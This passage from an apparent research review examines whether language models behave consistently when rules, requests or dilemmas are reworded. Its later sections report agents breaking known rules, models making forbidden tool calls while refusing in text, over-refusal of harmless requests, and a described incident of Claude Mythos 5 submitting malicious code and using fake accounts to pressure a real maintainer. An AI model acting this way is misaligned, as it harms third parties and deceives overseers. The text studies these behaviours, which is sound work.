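Prediction 1, that accuracy differs widely between isomorphs, holds only in a weaker form. In the cleanest cases, where only names change, strong models lose between a few points of accuracy and a quarter of the problems they had solved. That is more than they usually lose when formatting changes, but far less than the sixteenfold difference in people's solution times. However, these studies mostly report accuracy, so they don't show whether awkward forms took the models more effort.

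None of the studies tests prediction 2 properly, because none varies the number of rules in both an easy and an awkward form. Hao and colleagues' results are weak evidence against it. Gibberish names caused more losses than descriptive names did, by 5.9 points on the easiest Putnam problems, 5.5 on the middle ones and 4.5 on the hardest. If awkward names add to an already heavy load, this difference should have grown as the problems got harder.

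The evidence on prediction 3 is mixed. Well-chosen rewrites help, especially for weak models. But software that tracked the Tower made results worse, and code did not reliably close any gap. Converting geometry problems cut Claude Haiku 4.5's gap from 14 points to two, but it also raised scores on every form above 90%, close to the ceiling.

For prediction 4, the geometry results show a strong link between solving a problem in one form and solving it in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 94 problems in ordinary form, and it solved 69 of those in vector form too. It solved only four of the 63 others in vector form. Some of this link must exist because certain problems are easier in any form.

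Hao and colleagues came closer to testing transfer directly. They took problems that four models had solved in their original form but failed after renaming, and let the models try again with the opening of their own correct solution, translated into the new names. This did not reliably help more than trying again without it. The opening of an expert's solution did help, with 90 attempts succeeding only with it and 28 succeeding only without it. Solving a problem in one form therefore doesn't seem to give a model much that it can use in another, although each opening stopped at the first equation and may have contained too little.

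Prediction 5 has only indirect support. A well-chosen rewrite added 11 points on average, but it would have added nothing if models routinely translated awkward problems into a better form themselves. The gain was only two points for GPT-5-mini, which may do more of this translating unprompted or may depend less on wording. Reading the models' working would help to distinguish these two explanations.

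## Do models still follow a rule when its wording changes?

Rules are in one respect easier to test than maths problems, because a short program can check whether an answer has at least 400 words or contains no commas without anyone judging the answer's quality. The best models now do very well on IFEval, a standard set of 541 prompts containing such rules. GPT-5 follows every rule in 95.9% of them.

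### Cousin prompts

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested whether scores like this hold when the prompt changes slightly. They used a language model to write nine "cousins" of each IFEval prompt. Three cousins reword the prompt. Three add another rule, which is compatible with the first and isn't scored. The last three slightly change the rule or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model passes a case only if it succeeds on the original prompt and all nine cousins.

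GPT-5 did best of the 46 models tested, passing 78.4% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model, fell from 92.1% on the original prompts to 71.0%, and GPT-3.5 fell from 61.6% to 27.9%. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts but seventh on the full sets.

Wording accounts for at most 5.5 of the 17.5 points GPT-5 lost, because it still passed 90.4% of cases when the test included only the original prompt and its three reworded versions. "Around 450 words" is a different and harder rule than "at least 400 words", so a model that follows one but breaks the other has shown a limit to its competence without violating invariance.

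More prompts also mean more chances to fail. To allow for this, Dong and colleagues ran each original prompt ten times on four models. Llama 3.3 70B obeyed the rules in all ten runs for 85.6% of prompts, compared with 71.0% for the ten cousins. But the repeated runs used a temperature of 1, while in the main test the model always picked the most likely token, so the repeats probably overstate the noise. For scale, Llama lost 6.5 points over ten identical prompts at that temperature, compared with 3.2 points over the original and three rewordings.

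Some rules are much more fragile than others. When told to give their answer a title, six strong models did so in 99.1% of prompts, and under all ten versions of a task in 96.0% of cases. When told to write entirely in capital letters, they did so in 79.7% of prompts, and under all ten versions in 38.7% of cases. GPT-5 obeyed the capitals rule in 80.4% of prompts, and under all ten versions in 44% of cases. If its failures on different versions had been independent, it would have obeyed under all ten in only 11% of cases, so some of these tasks must be hard in almost any version.

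### One rule in many phrasings

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, isolate the effect of wording better because they keep the rule the same while rephrasing it. They asked 13 models 100 short factual questions, told them to answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and collected three answers for each phrasing of the rule. The main results leave out two Gemini models, whose saved answers were only a few words long regardless of the target, possibly because of a fault in how the study collected them.

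The other 11 models gave answers of the right length 49.5% of the time when the rule was "Answer using exactly N words". This fell to 39.0% with "Do not use more or fewer than N words" and to 28.9% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". In a second round with more phrasings, the lowest score was 18.7%, for "Use no word count except N". The "exactly N words" phrasing scored 49.2% in that round, almost the same as before, so noise explains very little of these differences.

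It would be natural to blame the negative wording, but "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain version. Some positive phrasings also did badly. A further comparison on nine models included a longer positive sentence and another that puts the number at the end, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". These are the results for five of the models:

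| Model | Plain | Longer | Number at the end | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 64% | 36% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 63% | 60% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59% | 59% | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 55% | 57% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49% | 35% | 22% | 5% |
| Average of all nine | 55% | 48% | 37% | 34% |

I find the third column the most striking, because its sentence is ordinary English and hard to misread. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 45 points on it but did well on the clumsy "avoid" version, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on the third column's wording and poorly on "avoid". A benchmark that uses only one phrasing will therefore favour some models over others. With "Use no word count except N", Opus dropped from first to fifth among the 11 models, and 24.1% of the model pairs that had a clear order swapped places.

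Five people read six of the phrasings, and at least 90% of their judgments for each one were that it required an exact count. They agreed unanimously that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" did, yet it lowered the models' score by 12.2 points. "Use no word count except N" is a less convincing restatement because it is odd English and a model might take it as an instruction not to mention word counts. When GPT-5.5 was supposed to give the chemical symbol for gold in five words, it answered "Au".

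How much the wording matters depends on the rule. Six models used a given keyword exactly once in 77.4% of answers under the plain phrasing and 44.3% under the worst. For a rule allowing any length from 8 to 12 words, compliance was 89.4% under the plain phrasing and 80.6% under the worst. For a rule requiring a reply in pure JSON, compliance was higher under "avoid" (20.6%) than under the plain phrasing (13.1%), but the whole increase came from GPT-4o mini. Two Claude models scored zero under every phrasing of that rule.

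These tests also covered only quick answers. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, and answers were limited to 120 tokens, including any visible draft. A model that can write a sentence, count the words and correct it before replying might be much less sensitive to phrasing.

### One policy as prose and as JSON

The format of a rule can also affect how well a model applies it. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) tested a filter that blocks messages to a coding agent if they contain passwords, personal data or confidential material. The filter is a language model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with the company's policy in its prompt. On 927 artificial messages, it was right 96.8% of the time with the policy in prose and 90.7% with the same policy in JSON. With the prose version, it caught more of the sensitive messages (96.5% against 92.7%) but also blocked more harmless ones (3.0% against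 1.3%).

The 6.1-point difference in accuracy doesn't fit the other figures. The test had 368 sensitive messages and 559 harmless ones, so the JSON version's miss and false-alarm rates imply about 27 misses and 7 false alarms, or 96.3% accuracy, only half a point below prose. The paper's other comparison prompts show similar mismatches, so its accuracy figure probably reflects errors that the two rates leave out, perhaps messages the model marked for human review. Park and colleagues also seem to have refined only the prose version, over three editing sessions.

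Based on the two error rates, JSON caused about 14 more misses and 10 fewer false alarms. This looks more like a change in how readily the model blocks a message than a failure to understand the policy.

### Refusing the same request in five forms

No program can reliably check whether a model has refused a dangerous request, so refusal studies need a judge. Zhou and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge how five models responded to 370 harmful requests, each in its standard form and in four rewordings. None of the five models came from Anthropic, which developed the judge. On 185 responses, the judge agreed closely with a human annotator.

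The average rate of unsafe responses changed little with the wording. Across the five models, it was 12.4% for the standard form and between 7.9% and 12.5% for the reworded forms. Only six of the 20 comparisons with the standard form were statistically significant, and in five of those the rewording made the model safer. No single rewording was the most dangerous for every model.

Individual requests were much less stable:

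| Model | Unsafe in the standard form | Safe in the standard form but unsafe in another | Harmless requests newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

For 27.8% of requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe response in at least one of the five forms, nearly twice its rate in the standard form. Across the models, this share ranged from 12% to 28%. It would have ranged from 26% to 58% if failures in the five forms had been unrelated, so many of the failures were on the same requests. On average, testing one form revealed 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five, and testing three revealed 85%.

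The result is more convincing because the noise floor, measured on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, was zero. The judge assessed each repeated response afresh, so its random errors should have shown up in that measurement too. The repeats can't rule out errors that the judge makes only with certain forms, and they don't cover the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest effect.

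A rewording might also have changed what a request asked for. The judge rated three of the forms as preserving the intent in 92% to 94% of cases and the fourth in only 82%, which may partly explain why the fourth looked safer. Leaving out the doubtful rewordings lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's union rate only slightly, to 25.9%.

Zhou and colleagues list several other limits. They tested only single messages, in English and Chinese, at a temperature of zero. Three of the four rewordings relied on the same translation software. Responses stopped after 256 tokens, which may have hidden some unsafe content. All five models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's strongest models.

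The last column of the table shows the opposite mistake, refusing harmless requests. Of 250 such requests, each model refused between 6% and 18% in some reworded form after answering the standard one. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the harmless requests cover different topics from the harmful ones and the noise floor comes only from the harmful set. But they suggest that rewording makes a model's decisions less consistent in general, rather than only making it less safe.

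### Why harmless requests get refused

A single word can be enough to cause a refusal. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless requests that eight small models tended to refuse and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most two points, so the drop wasn't just noise. However, the researchers chose the word by measuring its effect inside a model, so these figures describe the most influential word in a request.

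Safety training may create this problem. A harmful request in the training data usually contains harmless parts too, such as "Can you help me" or a mention of making a video, and the model learns to refuse the whole request. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, removed the harmful part of such requests. A version of Llama 3 8B without safety training refused 3.6% of the harmless fragments that remained. After training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary helpful replies, it refused 71.4%.

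Xue and colleagues then reworded the leftovers to be less and less like the originals, and refusals fell to 45.4% for the least similar versions. This supports the idea that a model learns to refuse whatever resembles any part of its training examples, including the innocent parts. But those versions also left out details, so their content had changed as well as their wording. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. Larger models with more varied training may be better at separating harm from wording.

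### Do models misunderstand the rule or fail to apply it?

Prediction 6 was that a model may state a rule correctly and still break it when it is hard to apply. The wording studies can't settle this, because none of them first asked the models what each phrasing required. Some of Zhan and colleagues' results look like misunderstanding. When models broke the keyword rule under the "avoid" phrasing, they mostly left the keyword out, as if the rule were to avoid the word itself. But GPT-5 also often failed to write entire answers in capitals, and it's hard to believe that it misunderstood what capital letters are.

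One rule in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) forbids a particular letter. Claude Opus 4.7 broke this rule 146 times. In 46 of those cases, it restated the rule in words that contained the letter. In another 28, it used the letter while explaining that it couldn't do the task, which a strict checker also counts as a violation.

Ignorance of a rule doesn't seem to be the main reason models fail to follow it, because reminders don't reliably help. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) put a game-theoretic decision rule into the prompts of three models, and this didn't reliably make any of them follow it. Claude Haiku's main difficulty was applying the rule. Dong and colleagues also found that a general instruction to follow instructions better didn't improve results. When they asked Qwen3-8B how confident it was that it would obey each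 prompt, its answers predicted success barely better than chance.

A model that knows a rule may fail a task for reasons unrelated to the rule. In Liu, Li and colleagues' *ICLWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98% of questions about the rules for robot tasks but completed only 20% of those tasks. Controlling a robot arm is difficult whatever the rule, so this gap is weak evidence about rule-following. On computer tasks, the model succeeded 76% of the time with one rule, but succeeded with all three alternative rules on 38% of tasks. Three independent attempts at 76% would all succeed 44% of the time, so much of that drop may come from requiring three successes instead of one.

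*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that agents break rules they know. It tested 12 open models on office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. In one example, a payment needs two signatures and the payment software shows that one is missing. The agents broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user had stated it and in 32.2% when it was in a company document. These rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6% when the agents were told to keep working until the task was done.

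The agents had rarely overlooked the document. When they were instructed to keep going, 98.3% of violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. In the wider sample, agents most often excused violations by citing the user's goal.

Moving a rule from the user's message to a document changes more than its representation. A user's explicit instruction may seem more authoritative, and it also tells the agent which items the rule covers, which the agent otherwise has to work out from the software. But the payment example is close to the earlier test for separating load from priorities, because the agent can see that the approval is missing when it pays. In Knowles and Delaney's account of illegal moves, people fail to check a move or get the check wrong.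 Many of these agents apparently made the check, got the right answer and went ahead anyway. That is a failure of values more than of competence, and it isn't universal. Six of the 12 models broke document rules in at most 6.2% of runs without the extra pressure, and GLM 5.3 did so in only 1.0% even with it.

For refusals, each explanation seems to be right some of the time. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) separates a model's recognition of harm from the later step that produces a refusal, and finds that post-training mainly strengthens the later step. When a model wrongly answers a harmful request, sometimes the signals for both harm and refusal are weak, and sometimes the model still recognises the harm but doesn't refuse.

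## Does a refusal in conversation carry over to actions taken with tools?

Zhou and colleagues' test of reworded requests scored only what models wrote, but an agent can also do harm through a tool call. Suppose a hospital worker asks a model for a patient's full record without filing the access request the hospital requires. In an ordinary chat, the model can only reply in words, but inside the hospital's software it may also have a tool that fetches the record. A model that refuses in chat because the lookup is unauthorised should also refuse when it has the tool, since the worker, the record and the missing permission are the same.

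One reason for a model to be more careful with tools than in chat is that a tool call reveals the record as soon as it runs, while a reply that only agrees to fetch the record reveals nothing. But whoever connected the tool presumably wanted the model to use it, and the hospital's software may check permissions itself, so a model might reasonably infer from the tool's presence that some lookups are allowed. Refusing in chat and acting with the tool is therefore inconsistent only if the request is clearly forbidden in both settings.

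### Refusing after the call

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models make forbidden tool calls even when they refuse the request in text. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acted as assistants in six regulated fields such as law, finance and education. Their mock tools returned invented private data, and most of the users asked for things the assistant shouldn't provide. A program checked every tool call against rules about forbidden actions. A run counted as a gap if the model made a forbidden call but its final message refused the request and contained no private data.

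In a third of the runs, the instructions required the model to check that a request was authorised before calling any tool, and to explain why it couldn't comply if the request seemed to break privacy rules. There were still 219 gaps in roughly 4,500 runs (about 5%), and every model had some. As a share of the runs that ended in a clean refusal, gaps ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. Under instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused.

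The models made the forbidden calls before giving the refusal that the researchers scored. Some may have looked up a file, seen that it was private and declined to pass it on, which is different from refusing and then acting anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this but argue that the lookup is itself the violation, which is fair when the instructions say to check first.

A more serious limit is that the model had tools in every run. Both measurements come from the same run, although later papers describe the study as comparing a chat version of each request with a tool version. The results show that a written refusal is poor evidence that a model has done nothing, but they can't show whether a model that refuses in ordinary conversation would act if it had tools.

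Cartagena and Teixeira suspect that safety training has shaped what models write more than which tools they call. But the safety instructions also raised the share of runs without a forbidden call in all six models, for example from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2. They also play down Claude Sonnet 4.5's large lead on this measure, because that model mostly avoided tools and did badly, like the others, when it used one. Using no tool is the right behaviour when a model should refuse a request, though, so looking only at runs with tool calls leaves out most of the successes.

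### Conditioned divergence

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested conversation and tool use separately. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three: a plain chat request, a request with tools available, and a request with tools and more pressure to comply. Half the sets were harmful and half harmless. A program checked each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected health information or leaving out a required approval.

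Their main measure is conditioned divergence:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in conversation that lead to an unsafe call with tools) / (all requests refused in conversation).

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests and refuses 60 of them in conversation. With tools, it makes an unsafe call on 15 of those 60 and on 16 of the other 40. Its conditioned divergence is 15/60, or 25%, which excludes the 16 because the model never refused those requests. The model acts unsafely on 40% of the requests it didn't refuse, so its refusals in conversation predict safer behaviour with tools. If both rates were 25%, a tester would learn nothing about the model's actions from its refusals.

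Under ordinary tool prompts, conditioned divergence ranged from about 10% to 52% across five open models. The last column below is calculated from the rates Gupta and colleagues published.

| Model | Refused in conversation | Unsafe call on refused requests (conditioned divergence) | Unsafe call on requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
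| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Refusals in conversation partly carried over to actions taken with tools. Llama was half as likely to act unsafely on a request it had refused as on one it hadn't. For Qwen and Command R, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Adding pressure raised conditioned divergence to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral, but not for the other three models.

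Command R's figure is low partly because it uses tools less often in general. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

### Was it really the same request?

Gupta and colleagues' chat prompts never mention tools, while their tool prompts name the tool to use. The wording and the availability of tools therefore change together, and the researchers concede that they can't attribute the gap to the tools alone. They also report no repeated runs of the same prompt, so it is unknown how much the results vary by chance.

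A refusal in conversation may also mean only that the model has no way to do the task, in which case a later tool call wouldn't contradict it. One chat prompt asked for a student's full academic history to be sent to a personal email address, bypassing the usual procedure. Llama replied, "I can't fulfill that request," which was literally true because it had no tools. Gemma's reply to the same prompt cited ethics and the law, so at least some refusals were about the harm.

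Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, controlled the wording better by keeping the text of each harmful request unchanged and varying only the instructions and tools around it. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of the requests in conversation and 96% when the instructions cast it as an agent but gave it no tools. With tools visible, it refused 55%, even though the instructions asked for a reply in ordinary English. When told to act, it refused 10%. All eight open models in the study refused less often when told to act than in conversation, with drops of 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Making the tools visible accounted for 23% to 62% of the drop, depending on the model.

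This is good evidence that wording doesn't explain the whole gap, but some of the drop could come from a difference in scoring. A language model judged the chat replies, whereas a program checked the tool runs for calls to particular functions. Rodríguez and colleagues also turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the models had less chance to think about a request before acting on it.

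Scoring by program can also flag harmless behavior. One of Gupta and colleagues' rules flags any call whose text contains words that suggest evading a policy, so a model can trigger it by copying the user's phrasing into a search box. Together, the 20 rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model. That is far too few to explain Qwen's 52%. But instructions that stressed safety cut Gemma's divergence from 25% to 3%, about the rate at which the rules misfire.

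In another case, Gemma refused to open a restricted legal file but offered to demonstrate how it would use the search tool, saying it would not run the search. The demonstration was a working tool call with access to privileged material turned on. Gupta and colleagues present this as a refusal that didn't prevent the action. It may instead have been a competence failure, in which the model didn't understand that writing the call would run it. The call would have opened the file either way, but more safety training might not fix a competence failure.

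Both studies tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and size did not consistently predict how the models behaved. In Rodríguez and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 70B lost far fewer refusals than the 8B version, but Qwen3 32B lost more than Qwen3 8B. The two studies therefore provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

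Evidence about stronger models comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing models on a cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the challenge, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

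Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally limit cyber misuse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and AISI accepting that its test design had partly enabled it.

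Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation for AISI, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of the work with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test and that the internet connection was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

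With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate didn't change. It still attacked in every run with all 16 additions.

An explicit ban worked much better than evidence of harm, which Mythos 5 could interpret correctly but which made no visible difference to what it did. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This shows that it could stop, though the remaining attacks are still alarming because the section was unambiguous.

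This comparison avoids the main weakness of the tool studies, because the model had the same information when it answered and when it acted. The question directed its attention to the maintainer, which guarantees the kind of check that Knowles and Delaney's puzzle solvers could forget to make. In the middle of a task, the model has to think of the check itself, and apparently it often didn't. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm. If missing checks are the main cause of the attacks, asking the question and then letting the model continue should reduce them.

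Mythos 5 sometimes considered the matter and reached a convenient answer, so forgetting to check can't be the whole explanation. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They point out that Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models, and that all the clearly invalid ones favoured continuing.

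The one-sidedness of the bad arguments is weaker evidence of a motive than it looks. The maintainer was real, so bad arguments were likely to conclude the opposite, and a model that has learned to expect cybersecurity tests to be simulated would make the same mistake without any motive. But that expectation doesn't easily explain why Mythos 5 kept attacking even with a summary that led it, when asked, to say that the attack would hurt a real person.

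Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also showed this gap. They often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5, the seventh model tested, never attacked. However, when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

These tests all started from one incident, at a point where the model was already about to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which the model had to decide for itself whether to attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Opus 4.8 did so in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 in none.

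The low rates don't all reflect restraint. When GPT-5.5 held back, the main reason in its written reasoning was that an attack would be impractical, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be harmful or out of scope. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out such activity more often than either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is hard to interpret because Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have believed that nobody could get hurt, though the attacks were still outside its instructions.

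The newer Anthropic models may attack less often because they are better aligned, or because they are better at spotting tests. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while its successors did so much more often. Models that suspect such a test generally don't attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

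## Do moral judgments and preferences survive a change of framing?

When investigators asked Mythos 5 whether its attack would be harmful, it often said yes and attacked anyway. Comparing a model's judgments with its actions only makes sense if the judgments are stable. A model that condemned an attack under one description and excused the same attack under another would have no settled judgment for its actions to contradict.

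When a model's moral judgment changes under a new framing, a tester has to ask whether that framing gave the model a reason to change it. Human judgments are an imperfect standard for comparison because they also shift with order and wording. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) says it is unsettled whether models' judgments shift more than people's.

### Rewording a medical dilemma

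A baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want treatment to continue, but several clinicians think more procedures and sedation would be disproportionate. Should the team continue intensive care, or remove the breathing tube and keep the baby comfortable?

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces 50 cases like this, each with two medically reasonable options. Twenty-five American doctors answered them, and in 24 cases neither option won more than 70% of the votes. The 12 models tested were far more decisive. Given each case ten times, a typical model made the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of the cases.

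To test whether this consistency depended on wording, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reworded cases. They replaced between 20% and 100% of the words in phrases that expressed the competing values, such as a patient's stated wish. The models departed from their usual choice in 3% of runs with the original text and in fewer than 9% at every level of rewording. When the researchers reversed a phrase's meaning, so that a patient who had preferred treatment A now preferred treatment B, the figure rose to 23%.

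A faithful paraphrase changes nothing morally relevant, so ideally it would flip judgments no more often than rerunning the same prompt does, and these models come close to that. Chandak and colleagues report that paraphrases and plain reruns are statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.58). But their test compares ranks, so it is poor at detecting an increase confined to a few cases when most flip rates are near zero. They also found a tiny but reliable tendency for heavier rewording to cause more flips. Paraphrasing therefore probably raises the flip rate slightly, by less than six points.

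More than three-quarters of the runs kept the same choice even after a reversal, and these are harder to interpret. Each case involves two to four competing values, and the researchers seem to have reversed one at a time, so the original choice could still be the better one. But some models may hardly have used the phrase. Chandak and colleagues estimated from each model's choices how much weight it gave to four values, and GPT-5.2 gave patient autonomy 6%, against 44% for the doctors as a group. A model that gives so little weight to a patient's wishes will make the same choice however they are reworded, and often even when they are reversed.

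Other recent models look similarly steady. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten reworded pairs of moral scenarios, and each model's verdicts matched on nine or ten of them. Ten pairs are too few to estimate the flip rate. Results may also change between versions of a model. When Chandak and colleagues reran the original 50 cases on GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its majority choice differed from GPT-5.2's on six.

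### Who tells the story

Retelling a story from another point of view changes more than its wording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways, and four other models, all now old, judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

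| Model | Flips after small edits | Flips after a new point of view | Flips after added persuasion | Dilemmas on which three identical runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

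The small edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one, such as a remark about the weather. Such edits probably do change a few verdicts in every hundred, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider the 7.5% flip rate to be within the noise. The last column isn't quite the right comparison for that rate, because it counts the dilemmas on which three runs weren't unanimous, whereas a flip means that one new run differed from the majority of those three. Noise alone would cause flips only a third to two-thirds as often as it breaks unanimity, which is about 3% to 6% here.

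Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. Replacing the forum's slang with "Am I at fault?" while keeping the first person changed 21.3% of verdicts, and retelling the story in the third person, with the narrator called "the main person", changed 27.3%.

The events are the same in every version, but the narrator's role changes. A first-person account comes from someone with a stake in the answer, and a sensible reader allows for that. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that their rewrites can also affect how deliberate an act seems or how distant the people feel. They also say they tailored their evaluation prompts to each format, so the instructions may have changed along with the story. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses a tighter design, changing a scenario from "you" to the third person while keeping the facts, the sentence order and nearly the same length.

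Sycophancy doesn't fit this pattern. If the models had been siding with a narrator they took to be the user, they should have blamed that person more when the story was retold as being about a stranger. Instead, they less often blamed only one party, whichever it was, and more often blamed everyone or no one. Sycophancy does appear when each side of a conflict tells its own version. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model sided with both narrators about 45% of the time, and training it to argue more decisively barely changed this.

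Many flips also matter less because they don't change whether the narrator is blamed, which is what the narrator asked. Across all 11 rewrites, 12.4% of verdicts changed, and 58% of those changes moved the narrator from blamed to cleared or the reverse. That is about 7% of all verdicts.

The added persuasion, by contrast, gives the model something new to consider. In one dilemma, a man asks his girlfriend, who gets anxious after caffeine, whether she is sure she wants Earl Grey. This upsets her, and he wonders whether he was wrong to question her. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. He treated her the same way in both versions, but someone who dismisses a partner's complaint has arguably behaved worse than someone who worries about it, so the changed verdicts are not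 clearly mistakes.

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) slanted each scenario toward the option a model had originally rejected. When the rewrites highlighted different values, three small open models changed their choices 36.3% to 47.2% of the time on average, compared with 18.0% to 21.5% for plain paraphrases. More vivid wording changed choices no more often than paraphrasing did. The rewrites were meant to keep the facts constant, but one example changes "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate". A moderator has to decide whether the post is harmful, so a changed answer there could be the right one.

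### How the tester asks

A tester can also change the procedure without changing the story. In most of their study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict and then an explanation. On a sample of 1,200 texts, they also tried two variations, asking for the explanation first and moving the instructions into the system message, a separate field that developers use for standing instructions. Any two of these three procedures gave the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

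The position of the instructions has no bearing on who behaved badly, so verdicts that change with it are the clearest failure of invariance in the study. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude 3.7's on 100 unedited dilemmas. Changes are easier to defend when the model is asked for its explanation first, because it can reason before giving a verdict, and the resulting verdict may be better.

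Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that procedure mattered more than anything else they varied. I'm not convinced, because the two halves of the study used different mixtures of dilemmas. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed only the other party, and those verdicts are by far the steadiest. The sample of 1,200 was split equally among four verdicts, as judged by GPT-4.1, so it had many more fragile cases, which flip more often for any reason, including noise.

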